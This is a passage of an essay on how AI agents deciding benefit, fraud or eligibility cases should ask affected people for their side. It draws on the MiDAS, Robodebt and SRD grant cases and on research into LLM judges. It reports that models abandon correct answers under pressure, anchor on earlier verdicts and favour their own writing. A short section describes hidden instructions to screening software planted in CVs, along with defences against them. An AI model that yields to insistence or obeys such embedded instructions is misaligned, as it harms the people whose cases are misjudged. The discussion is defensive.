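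The agent could instead make a provisional finding and list the missing facts. The list helps the next reader only if it is specific. Rather than "Further information may be required," the agent could write, "Credit data shows a second adult at this address since May. Nobody has asked the tenant who this is. It could be a partner, a lodger or someone who has moved out." But another program might read the word "ineligible" and stop the payment without reading the note. Liu and colleagues don't count it as abstention when an agent expresses doubts about a critical action but takes it anyway, and an operator shouldn't either. The provisional finding should have its own status that can't trigger a payment change or a rejection.

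Passing the case to a person is usually best, but only if that person can contact the claimant and has time to do so. In HMRC's pilot, experienced officers had only the file to work from, and they suspended many eligible families.

In most cases the agent should combine these options by sending the case, with its list of questions, to someone who can ask them, while the person's existing payments or access continue. First-time claims need a deadline so that they don't wait indefinitely. The agent should also report clearly that it has stopped and why. Liu and colleagues don't count silently halting as abstention, and a claim that disappears from the agent's output may not reach anybody.

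### Anthropic's guidance on limited context

Anthropic's constitution partly supports this approach. Anthropic notes that Claude may not know the legitimate reasons for activity that looks suspicious, and can't always verify claims, gather more information or consult colleagues. Claude's errors can also repeat across many conversations. An agent that misreads a flight record may make the same mistake in every file it handles, harming many families where one official's mistake would harm one. Anthropic generally prefers that Claude raise concerns, seek clarification or decline to proceed rather than intervene on its own. It also wants Claude to raise concerns before starting a task, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline to operate rather than stop halfway through.

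Anthropic wrote this guidance mainly about an agent that discovers apparent fraud by its own operator. Extending it to a claimant or customer seems reasonable because the agent lacks context in much the same way. Under the constitution, Claude should also care about the wellbeing of people it isn't working for and be honest with them, though without representing their interests. None of this requires Claude to get their account before helping to decide against them.

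The constitution also lists the opposite fault of checking in or asking clarifying questions more than necessary "for simple agentic tasks". Training an agent to avoid unnecessary questions could also stop it from asking necessary ones. Reformatting a spreadsheet of claims is a simple task, but refusing a claim may not be, even if it takes fewer steps.

### The operator's duty and the agent's part in it

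The operator still has a duty to hear the affected person when its agent can't contact them. Only the operator can open a channel, pay staff to read the replies and hold a decision until they arrive. Anthropic's own terms support this, because operators who accept its usage policies take on responsibility for using Claude appropriately on their platforms. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* criticises Anthropic for giving a model the discretion of a professional when it has no licence to lose and no liability for a bad call. Even if one rejects that criticism, the model's lack of liability is a good reason to keep the duty with the operator, who can repay a family that loses its income because of a bad decision.

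The agent should not present a case as settled before anyone has heard from the affected person. If it reports "undeclared partner confirmed" when it has seen only a credit record, the official reading the report has no reason to call the person and check. The agent should state what the record shows, what it has inferred and whether anyone has asked the person for their side.

The agent should still follow instructions not to contact someone, because the operator may know something it doesn't, such as that there is an abusive partner or a confidential report. It can obey an instruction not to write to the tenant and still record that nobody has asked for her side. But if the operator tells it to record the allegation as confirmed, it should refuse, because that would be false. If the operator orders it to cut off someone's income without a hearing or a stated exception, it should object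 before it starts and decline to carry out that step.

The official who receives the case then has to ask the person for their side, or identify the exception that makes asking unnecessary. The agent's inability to contact the person is not an exception, because the official can phone them.

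## Putting the question and dealing with silence

An official who phones a claimant and asks whether her form is correct will usually hear that it is, since she filled it in that way because she thought so. To get a useful answer, the official or the agent has to tell her six things, preferably in this order:

1. what the operator suspects, and the data behind the suspicion;
2. what would resolve it;
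3. what will happen if she doesn't answer;
4. the date by which she needs to answer;
5. where she can get help;
6. how she can reach a human.

The agent has to state the suspicion specifically enough for the affected person to check it against her own papers, so it should name the record, its source, the period and the figure. If the operator suspects that she lied, the agent has to tell her that too, as the Home Office should have done in *Balajigari*. Someone who thinks she is clearing up a discrepancy will just correct the number. She may not mention that she filled in the form from a hospital bed unless she knows that officials doubt her honesty.

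The affected person also needs to know what proof would settle the matter, which is hard to work out from a 73-question form like HMRC's. The agent should accept more than one kind of proof, because a cleaner who works for cash has no pay stubs.

The time it takes to get the proof is a better starting point for the deadline than the minimum waits of 10 to 30 days set by American statutes. If a bank needs two weeks to send old statements, a ten-day deadline mainly penalises people whose banks are slow.

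Giving people a phone number helps only if someone answers their calls. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports that Michigan's unemployment agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered while its MiDAS software was accusing claimants of fraud.

### A leading form and an open question

Michigan got nearly all of this wrong in the questionnaire it sent to those claimants. The questionnaire usually opened with "A question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim," according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit over MiDAS. The agency warned claimants that if they didn't respond, it would decide on the information it had, and that intentional false statements carried penalties. It didn't tell them what that information was, or that it would treat a missing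 response as fraud.

The agency's officials argued in court that the forms hadn't confused the plaintiffs. Judge David Lawson replied that the plaintiffs had understood the words but not why the agency suspected them. He thought the agency could easily have fixed this by adding a basic reason for its suspicion to the form, and he couldn't see what it gained by leaving the reason out.

The questions were multiple choice. Claimants had to say whether they had intentionally given false information, and to choose a reason, such as needing the money, why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question is leading because anyone who answers it seems to accept that they weren't entitled. In an earlier ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that MiDAS found intentional fraud whenever a claimant chose certain options, even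 if she had also indicated that she didn't mean to mislead anyone.

The agency's older forms had included facts about the allegation and left room for handwritten answers. CSG, a consultancy advising on the project, recommended removing some answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as one attributing the overpayment to a mistake. A dishonest claimant will probably tick "mistake" if it is offered, but without that option, a claimant who really did make a mistake may have no true answer to tick. The agency ignored CSG's advice to tell claimants that the inquiry was about fraud, that their employer had supplied evidence of an overpayment, and how much they might owe.

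An open question doesn't suggest an excuse or a confession for the claimant to copy. But it is harder to answer for people who write poorly, so an agent can add closed questions about plain facts, such as whether the claimant worked for a particular employer in March, as long as "I don't know" is an option. Michigan wanted tick boxes partly because its software could process them, but that reason no longer applies to an agent, which can read written answers.

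Suppose a SNAP household's reported pay for March doesn't match the employer's record. The state's agent could write:

> Dear Ms Reyes,
>
> We need to ask you about your pay for March before we decide whether to change your food benefits.
>
> You told us that you earned $1,900 at Lakeside Foods in March. The company's payroll record, which we received on May 12, shows $2,400. Our computer system found the difference. Nobody has decided which figure is right, and your benefits will stay the same while we wait for your answer.
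>
> Why do you think the figures are different? Please answer in your own words. A photo of your March pay stubs would help. If you don't have them, tell us what you remember and we will contact Lakeside Foods.
>
> Please answer by Friday, June 5. If we don't hear from you, we will try to reach you another way. If we still don't hear from you, a member of staff will decide using the records we have. If the higher figure is right and you still earn that much, your benefits could fall by about $120 a month from July.
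>
> If you need more time, an interpreter or help with your answer, call 555-0142. To speak to a person about your case, ask for Dana Ortiz at the same number. To check that this letter is real, call the number on the back of your benefit card.

The agent's statement that nobody has decided must be true when it sends the letter. If staff already suspect that Ms Reyes hid the extra $500, they must tell her and explain the penalty. The agent also leaves out likely explanations, such as overtime or back pay, because Ms Reyes can give her own.

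The line about checking that the letter is real is important because an unexpected request for pay stubs looks a lot like a scam. People who ignore the letter may be doing so out of caution.

### How Michigan turned silence into fraud

A good letter doesn't help if the person never reads it. The clearest example of an operator that didn't allow for this is Michigan, which ran MiDAS with automatic fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

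MiDAS compared what employers and claimants had reported, going back as far as six years, and issued the questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. Claimants had ten days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and fourteen if they used paper. Failure to answer in time led to a finding that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. MiDAS usually made these findings at night, though staff sometimes made them using the same decision trees. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, the agency took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

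The system did this by design. The state's tender documents required it to be able to issue a determination automatically when someone hadn't responded. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against the decision trees because a finding of fraud needs evidence.

Many claimants had stopped receiving benefits long before and had no reason to check their online accounts. The evidence showed that the agency sent emails, but they were generic and didn't suggest that anything important was waiting. Gilman's statement that the agency didn't email, write or phone to tell claimants to look matches what the plaintiffs alleged early in the case, before that evidence emerged.

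Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her account and emailed her to check it. She admitted that she periodically deleted such emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. In May 2015 the agency used MiDAS to determine, based on her failure to respond, that she had committed fraud, and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. The agency had given her ten days to answer and then waited about a year to act, so it had plenty of time to phone her.

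The agency made a worse mistake with Michelle Davison. It posted a questionnaire to an address in Flint in October 2014, and decided two weeks later that she was ineligible. In November that decision came back as undeliverable. In late December Davison phoned about her online account and gave the agency her new address. The agency now knew where she lived and that its letters hadn't been reaching her, but it didn't send the questionnaire again. Seventeen days after the call it issued another fraud determination. Davison said she first learned of the accusation when the government took her tax refund. She won a late appeal in 2017.

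It isn't clear who carried out the review behind the 93% error rate. A federal appeals court attributed it to the state's auditor, but the *Cahoo* plaintiffs never obtained such a report and had taken the figure from news articles. Gilman attributes the review to the unemployment agency. The agency completed a larger review in 2017 and found it had been wrong in 85% of the roughly 40,000 cases that software decided alone, and in 44% of about 22,600 that involved staff.

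An error here means the fraud finding was wrong, though some of these people may still have been overpaid. Two of the five *Cahoo* plaintiffs later signed settlements admitting fraud, although one maintained that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake. Even so, an error rate of 44% with staff involved is terrible. The rate was probably that high because staff followed the same rule about silence.

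### What the Michigan claimants won

In August 2015 the agency switched off the automatic fraud findings. The next month the US Department of Labor told it that every finding of fraud required a full investigation, including a chance for the claimant to rebut the allegations first. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Compensation took much longer. In *Cahoo*, the plaintiffs sued officials and contractors. Lawson ruled that the questionnaires were inadequate, but he left open how much the bad wording had harmed plaintiffs who said they had never seen it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ended the claims against the officials in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023). Two contractors settled in 2024 for $180,000 in total.

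*Bauserman*, a class action against the agency itself, achieved more. The agency had accused more than 40,000 people of fraud. It took Grant Bauserman's tax refunds before withdrawing its finding against him. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could sue the state for damages for violating their due process rights under the Michigan constitution. According to Gilman, the case ended in 2024 with a $20 million settlement.

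### Robodebt and the averaged income

The Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefit overpayments. Its software compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had reported every two weeks to Centrelink, the benefits agency. If the totals didn't match, Centrelink asked the person to explain. When people didn't answer or couldn't find their old payslips, it spread the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

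Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Her annual income was A$13,000, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. Centrelink's calculation would show her earning A$500 in every fortnight that she received benefits, and she would owe money because of income she didn't have in those fortnights.

Before Robodebt, staff who found a discrepancy could get payslips from the employer. The scheme shifted most of that work to the recipient, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. The first letters didn't include the number of the dedicated helpline, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out in 2017. The department then added it and began sending letters by registered post.

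Centrelink had written to an old address, so Deanna Amato, a local government worker in Melbourne, learned of her debt only when the government took her tax refund. She sued, and the department recalculated the debt from more than A$2,700 to less than A$2. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that the averaged income hadn't been an adequate basis for the debt.

*Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* (Recanati, 2024) puts the number of people wrongly flagged at over 381,000. The judge who approved a class settlement in 2021 called the scheme a "shameful chapter". The government paid A$112 million in that settlement, on top of refunding about A$750 million and cancelling the unpaid debts.

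A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would not comply with existing law. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. The class members reopened their case using evidence from the inquiry, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

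Robodebt is probably the more useful warning for someone designing an agent. Few developers would have an agent treat a missing reply as proof of fraud, but many would have it use the best available estimate if nobody replies, because that sounds reasonable. In Robodebt, the estimate came from an annual income total, which shows almost nothing about what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and her failure to answer a letter doesn't make it more accurate.

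Michigan made the same mistake. The agency's records showed Khadija Cole earning exactly $733.45 in each of thirteen consecutive weeks. She said this figure came from spreading her income across those weeks. Anyone who saw thirteen identical wages should have wondered whether they were real.

### Trying again when a letter fails

Michigan had a partial defence, because Cahoo had agreed to check her account and claimants who used the post had to keep their addresses up to date. The US Supreme Court had already considered that argument in *Jones v. Flowers* (2006).

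Gary Jones owned a house in Little Rock, Arkansas, and moved out when he separated from his wife. His mortgage company had always paid the property tax, so nobody paid it after he paid off the mortgage. The state sent a certified letter to the house to warn him that it would sell the property. Nobody signed for the letter or collected it from the post office, which returned it marked "unclaimed". Two years later the state published a notice in a newspaper and found a buyer. It sent Jones a second certified letter, which also came back, and then sold the house for roughly $21,000, although it was worth about $80,000. Jones heard about the sale when the buyer had an eviction notice delivered to Jones's daughter.

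The Court held, by five votes to three, that a state that learns its notice has failed must take further reasonable steps to reach the owner before selling the house, if any are practicable. Chief Justice Roberts compared the state to an official who watches a postman drop a stack of letters down a storm drain. He reasoned that anyone who really wanted to reach the owners would write the letters again. Jones had a legal duty to update his address, but Roberts held that he didn't lose his right to notice by neglecting that duty.

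The Court had inexpensive steps in mind. The state could have sent an ordinary letter, which needs no signature, or posted a notice on the front door. It didn't have to search for Jones's new address in the phone book, and the Constitution doesn't require that every notice arrive.

Justice Thomas argued in dissent that courts should judge a method of notice by what the sender knew when using it. Otherwise, he feared, each failed attempt would create a duty to make another. This worry is fair for an office that sends letters by hand, but weaker for an agent, which can send a text message for a few cents and automatically record that a letter came back. Reaching Davison required even less effort, because she had phoned the agency and given it her new address.

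### What an agent should do when nobody answers

Before an operator takes someone's silence into account, its agent should go through these steps:

1. **Confirm receipt.** Check for returned letters, bounced emails and undelivered texts, and let the person acknowledge the message without having to answer it yet.
2. **Change the channel.** If there is no sign that the message arrived, use a different route. A second email to a dead account achieves nothing.
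3. **Remind.** Send a reminder several days before the deadline, and state in the first line that the person could lose money.
4. **Extend the time.** Give more time to anyone who asks, and to people whose file suggests that they may struggle to respond.
5. **Record the silence as silence.** Write "no answer received" with a list of the attempts, and pass the case to someone who can decide it on the remaining evidence.

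Confirming that someone received a message is hard. In *Cahoo*, records showed that somebody had logged in to Hyon Pak's account around the time of the fraud findings, but it might have been his wife. A login or an opened email is some evidence that the person saw the message. A reply is much better evidence, even if it says only "I need another week".

Changing the channel can also create risks. A text about a fraud inquiry may appear on a phone that the whole family uses, so the agent should leave out the details and ask the person to call. The agent must also obey any ban on contacting someone at a particular address.

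The agent can look for signs of difficulty in the file, such as a disability, an earlier request for an interpreter or a recent stay in hospital, but it will miss many people this way. Daniel Brockie's trouble with documents came to light only after he had failed to write to the Parole Board. So it is sensible to grant the first extension to anyone who asks, without requiring a reason. If payments continue in the meantime, a few people will ask just to delay a decision they expect to lose, but a limit of one automatic extension keeps the cost small.

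If a claimant received the agent's question, silence may be some evidence that they are ineligible. Suppose an agent questions 100 claimants, of whom 60 are eligible, and every message arrives. If 20% of the eligible people and 60% of the others don't answer, the silent group contains 12 eligible people and 24 ineligible ones. A silent claimant then has a 67% chance of being ineligible, compared with 40% for claimants overall. But a third of the silent people are still eligible, so an operator that treats them all as cheats will often be wrong.

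Now suppose the agent posts its questions to accounts that hardly anyone opens, and 90% of each group fail to answer. The silent group contains 54 eligible people and 36 ineligible ones, the same proportions as before the agent asked, so silence from these accounts is no evidence of whether someone is eligible.

Silence can reasonably have consequences, because otherwise anyone with something to hide would stay silent. If an operator paying benefits has tried several channels and still can't confirm that someone is eligible, and the rules require confirmation, it can suspend her payments and restart them with arrears when she replies. It can't conclude that she lied, because her silence isn't evidence of what she knew when she filled in the form. Similarly, an employer can judge a job applicant on her original application without marking her down for not replying.

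### Forms with no room for the answer

People can also receive the question and answer it on time but have no way to give the fact that matters. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to about eight million people with little or no income. Since 2022, applicants have had to apply online. The social security agency compares their details with government databases and checks how much money has gone into their bank accounts. It rejects anyone whose accounts received more than R624 in a month.

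Suppose a woman's sister sends her R800 to buy a school uniform for the sister's child. The bank check shows the R800 but not its purpose. Twala (2025) explained in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* that the online form didn't let applicants add information beyond what it requested. They could appeal against a rejection, but the regulations barred them from relying on new evidence.

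Twala, a High Court judge in Pretoria, struck down the bank and database checks and the online-only rule in January 2025. He held that "income" meant money received regularly from work, business or investments, so a single payment for a uniform shouldn't count. He also deleted the word "not" from the regulation that said applicants may not use new evidence in appeals. The government had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. Twala added that even a broader appeal would come too late for people who need the money for food, which is a good reason to leave room for an explanation on the original form.

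None of this is settled, because Twala granted the government leave to appeal in March 2025. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had still not ruled in late November. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that the appeal judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills. The old limits on evidence probably still apply, because an appeal normally suspends this kind of order in South Africa.

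The Treasury warned the judges that expanding the grant as Twala ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. His order also requires a plan to raise the grant and the income limit, so we can't tell from this figure what it would cost to let people explain a deposit.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports campaigners' figures of a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals. The rejection rate doesn't prove that the rejected people were eligible. But if officials recheck the same data and can't accept new evidence, they will nearly always reach the same result, however many mistakes the data contains. If almost nobody wins an appeal, the operator should be suspicious of its appeals process.

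Germany's tax return has a better way to receive unexpected answers. If a taxpayer writes anything in its free-text field, her case goes to a human before the office issues its assessment, even if the software finds nothing unusual in it. She might explain, for example, that she is claiming a training course as a work expense and disagrees with the office's usual view of such courses.

German tax law also attaches a consequence to silence. Figures that employers, insurers and others send to the tax office count as the taxpayer's own unless she enters something different. This is easier to defend than Michigan's rule because an employer knows what it paid, the taxpayer can object to the assessment within a month, and nobody treats her silence as dishonest. That defence holds only if she can see the figures before she files.

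An agent should offer a free-text field with every question, including the closed ones. It can handle simple entries itself, such as a request for more time. When somebody raises a point that the agent has no rule for, or asks for a person to look at her case, the agent should send her words to a human unedited.

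## Weighing the answer

Suppose a ride-hailing company's agent asks a driver about a suspicious detour, and he replies: "Six years I've driven for you and this is how you treat me. The passenger wanted the pharmacy on Mill Road and I waited nine minutes. My rating is 4.9. Put my account back on."

The agent should start by listing the factual claims and identifying those relevant to the flag. The pharmacy stop could explain the detour. His years of service and his rating can't, though they may matter in choosing a penalty if he did break a rule. The agent then checks what it can. Location data will show whether the car stood still on Mill Road for nine minutes, and the company can ask the passenger. If the evidence supports his account, the agent withdraws the finding that he was padding the fare. If it supports only part of his account, the agent revises the finding to match. It then records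 what it checked, what it couldn't check, and why any remaining claim didn't persuade it.

That record can be accurate and still not help the driver much. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined explanations that 20 language models gave for refusing requests. An explanation passed only if changing exactly the facts it named would have got the request approved. Three AI judges rated 84–89% of the explanations as correct, but their ratings were little better than chance at identifying the ones that passed. When the researchers instead asked the judges whether acting on the explanation would work, one of them, GPT-6 Luna, was almost always right. So the agent should record what would have changed the finding, and the operator can have a second model check whether that change would have worked.

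### Giving way to insistence

Language models often drop a correct answer because somebody objects. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different one from another model. The models switched 56% of the time when the challenge included full reasoning, and 84.5% of the time when it was a casual "The answer should be C." Even when their first answer was right, the bare assertion changed it three times out of four.

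A well-made false argument can persuade a model even when nobody insists on it. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a coherent case for a wrong answer, with nobody claiming to disagree. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%.

Training an agent to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained a small Llama model to resist pressure on fact-checking questions. The model gave up correct answers less often, by 33 percentage points, but it also corrected its wrong answers less often after seeing real evidence, by about 50 points. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, found that simply instructing small models to resist pressure sometimes moved them away from the view being pressed,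 so a claimant who insisted might do worse than one who didn't.

Newer models differ both in how well they resist false assertions and in how readily they correct their own mistakes. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged models' answers to questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to false assertions least often, but it also corrected its own mistakes least often. Grok 4.6 resisted false assertions about as well and accepted many more corrections. An operator that tests only for resistance could easily choose a model that is worse at correcting its mistakes.

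Real replies usually mix insistence with information, as the driver's did. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage that supported one answer and a message from a user who insisted on another. A mid-sized Qwen model followed the passage 44% of the time and the user 22.5% of the time. The researchers then had the model mark which words were pressure and which were information, and adjusted its attention to each. With this change, it followed the passage 58% of the time and the user 5.5%. Most operators can't adjust a model's attention, but listing the factual claims in a reply before judging them may have some of the same effect.

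### Holding on to the first finding

The opposite failure is to read the reply and change nothing. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing an earlier verdict contributes to this failure. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a set of 222 marketing messages that another system had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the earlier label and 11.3% when it could. The researchers also attached false labels to messages the earlier system had classified correctly. Of the 167 that GPT-4.1 got right on its own, it changed 17 to match the false label. Reasoning step by step didn't clearly help. A warning to ignore the label worked on these messages but failed in a separate scoring test.

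Sometimes a model correctly identifies that a reply weakens its finding but doesn't revise the finding. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on logic puzzles about invented creatures and objects, adding one fact at a time. Nearly all the models handled facts that supported their current conclusion better than facts that defeated it. Several correctly answered that a new fact weakened the conclusion, then kept the conclusion. An operator can catch this by having the agent record separately whether the reply weakens the finding and what the finding now is. A person should review any case where the agent records that the reply weakens the finding but leaves the finding unchanged.

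Models are both too stubborn and too easily swayed. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two separate tendencies: models stick to what they have already said, and they overreact to anyone who contradicts them. Which tendency is stronger probably depends a good deal on how the operator presents the affected person's reply.

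It is therefore best to judge the reply in a fresh session, where the model sees the original records and the person's answer side by side, without the first verdict. Kim and Khashabi's results support the side-by-side comparison. When models compared two answers in a single prompt, they fixed more errors, after subtracting the correct answers they spoiled, than under any form of conversational challenge.

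### Writing style and second languages

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI models rewrite 1,000 complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education, wealth and location. Three AI systems then decided on a remedy. They awarded money slightly more often when the style was associated with older, better-educated and wealthier people, but every gap was under half a percentage point. Changing the relevant facts had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style.

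Those averages are reassuring, but individual results were less stable. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style first didn't fix this. It removed most of one system's education gap but reversed another's. Independent AI auditors also flagged 6.5% of the plain versions for changing a fact that could affect the remedy. The agent should therefore keep the original and judge from it. It could also judge a plain version and send the case to a person if the two decisions differ.

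Misreading is probably a bigger danger than snobbery. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of a set of exam questions correctly in standard English, but only 69% when they were in the English of native Arabic speakers and 74% in that of native French speakers. An agent can reduce the risk by letting people answer in their own language and repeating back what it understood: "You're saying the job ended on 3 March. Is that right?"

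An agent can also be unfair to careful people. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a Llama model rated hesitant interview answers as less competent than confident ones with the same technical content. A claimant who writes "I think it was March, but I'd have to check" is more honest than one who is certain of everything, and an agent shouldn't mark her down for it.

People who write with AI may have an advantage when an AI weighs their answer. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Candidates whose CVs were written by the same model that screened them were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Telling the screening model to ignore who or what wrote the CV, or letting smaller models vote as well, reduced the underlying bias by 17–63%.

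Having a person read every reply wouldn't necessarily remove this advantage. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes a study of more than 820,000 consumer complaints in which those written with AI help were more likely to get relief from companies. Some of the difference may reflect who uses AI, but the study's experiments also suggested that polished writing itself helped.

### Text aimed at the software

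Some job applicants have put instructions to screening software in their CVs, in print too small or too pale for a recruiter to notice. A reply to an agent's question can also contain instructions to the agent, hidden or in plain view.

The main protection is to restrict the model that reads replies to producing a list of claims, with no power to close a case or release a payment. The operator can also convert each document to show only what a human reader would see, which removes most hidden text. Neither measure is completely reliable, so a person should check any reply that seems to address the software.

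The facts in such a reply still count. If a CV contains a hidden instruction and also explains a two-year career gap, the explanation may be true. The applicant may not know about the instruction, which could have come with a template or from somebody she paid to improve her CV. An employer that wants to reject her because of the instruction would be judging her dishonest, so it should ask her about it first.

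### Whether asking rewards liars

Telling people what the operator suspects, and what would clear it up, also tells a dishonest person what to say. This is a good objection, and an agent can't guard against the problem if it judges replies by how convincing they sound.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models to sort 200 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The best, OpenAI's o3, was right 73.5% of the time, while GPT-4.1 caught only 14% of the fakes. When a user then disagreed, the models abandoned a correct answer in 13–27.5% of all trials. Jittham reports an average accuracy loss of 6.3 points, although the reported reversals imply about twice that. These models are no longer current, but people do only slightly better than chance on the same task, so the text itself probably contains little evidence of whether a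 review is genuine.

Checking works better because a specific lie has to be consistent with other facts. A driver's invented pharmacy stop is believable only if the car stopped near a pharmacy. The agent can make lying harder by asking for details that it can verify. The operator should also investigate a random sample of the explanations accepted without proof, because otherwise an excuse that works will spread unnoticed.

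Some liars will still get through, but refusing to ask also favours anyone who lied well enough on the original form to avoid a flag.

### Unproven and contradicted claims

A claim is unproven if the agent has found nothing that settles it either way. It is contradicted if the agent has found reliable evidence that would not exist if the claim were true. A cleaner who is paid in cash may not appear in payroll records, so her absence from them leaves her claim to have a job unproven. If she says she has never had a bank account and the agent finds one in her name with monthly deposits, that contradicts her claim, provided the account is really hers.

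The agent can't use the disputed record to contradict the person who disputes it. If a claimant says her employer reported the wrong wage, the employer's report doesn't show that she is wrong. A tax file that copied the figure from the same report doesn't either, although an agent could easily count the two as separate sources.

In ordinary civil cases, British and American courts ask whether a fact is more likely true than not. That standard is a sensible default for an agent, and a person's own statement can be enough to meet it. A plausible explanation of a £40 discrepancy, from someone whose earlier reports were accurate, should normally be enough. For larger sums, the operator can reasonably ask for supporting evidence. A finding of dishonesty should require stronger evidence, such as the "clear and convincing" evidence that American courts often require for fraud.

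Operators tend to overlook the honest people who are refused because they can't provide documents. Suppose 100 people send explanations, of which 80 are true. Requiring a bank statement stops 15 of the 20 liars, but also rejects 12 honest people who can't get one. The requirement is worthwhile only if wrongly clearing someone is at least 80% as harmful as wrongly refusing someone. If the operator also accepts a landlord's letter or a phone call to an employer, the requirement stops 13 liars and rejects only three honest people, so the threshold falls to 23%. HMRC went further when it accepted phone confirmations for Child Benefit without any documents.

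### What a human reviewer adds

A reviewer can phone the claimant, notice that she has misunderstood the question, and use discretion the agent doesn't have, but adds much less if they only read the agent's summary.

Evidence is mixed on how often people depart from a machine's recommendation. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In a laboratory experiment, an algorithm's advice led people to change their predictions in only 7% of cases. In other studies, people often overrode the software.

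None of these rates shows whether the reviewers judged well. A judge who agrees with the tool 70% of the time may have reached the same view on their own in the easy cases. Overriding the tool isn't always an improvement either. The review also discusses evidence that racial bias may explain some overrides.

A closer comparison comes from debt cases in which the court can rule against a defendant who never responded. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked the paperwork with or without an AI tool's recommendations. When the tool was wrong, people who saw its recommendation tended to get the right answer slightly less often than those who worked alone. It would be sensible to have reviewers read the claimant's reply and note their own view before they see the agent's.

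*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If an agent passes on only the cases it finds difficult, reviewers won't see the replies it confidently misread. They should therefore also get a random sample of cases where someone replied and the finding stayed the same.

### One claimant, three replies

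Ms Reyes, the food-aid claimant in the sample letter, reported earning $1,900 in March, while Lakeside Foods reported $2,400. Before she answers, the finding should say only that the figures differ and nobody knows why. Here are three replies she might send:

| Her reply | What the agent finds | Change in the finding |
|---|---|---|
| "They mix me up with another Reyes. My pay stubs are attached." | The stubs add up to $1,900, and Lakeside confirms that it credited her with $500 of a colleague's pay. | Her figure was right. Close the case and correct the record. |
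| "I sent the form before my last paycheck, and that one had $500 overtime. I'm back on normal hours. I lost the stub." | Her form is dated March 24 and payday was March 27. Lakeside hasn't answered questions about overtime or her current hours. | March income was $2,400. Treat the overtime as a one-off and leave future benefits alone. |
| "This is harassment. I left Lakeside on March 6, so $2,400 is impossible. Close this now." | On her March 24 form she listed Lakeside as her current job, and she signed timesheets there until March 27. | March income was $2,400. Reduce future benefits if she still earns that much. |

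In the second reply, her overtime and return to normal hours are unproven, but nothing contradicts them. The dates support her account of why she reported the lower figure. The agent should accept her word about her current hours and check it against her next wage report. Whether she owes anything for March depends on the program's reporting rules.

The third reply fails because of the form and the timesheets. The same reply without her anger should fail too. The agent still needs to ask Lakeside whether she works there now. If she left on April 6 and wrote the wrong month, her income has fallen and she may be due more food aid. If staff think she invented the date, they have to put that suspicion to her before they record it as a finding.

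## Testing whether an agent asks when it should

Weighing replies carefully helps only the people an agent has asked. Many published tests can't show whether an agent would ask, because they supply every fact the task needs. *InsClaimBench* (2026), for example, has models settle car, property and health insurance claims from complete claim files. A model could get the top score on that test and still refuse people with incomplete files without asking them for the missing information.

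A few recent tests leave facts out on purpose. The most informative is probably Ask2Decide, a planning test that Tang and colleagues released in November 2026.

### Which missing facts change the plan

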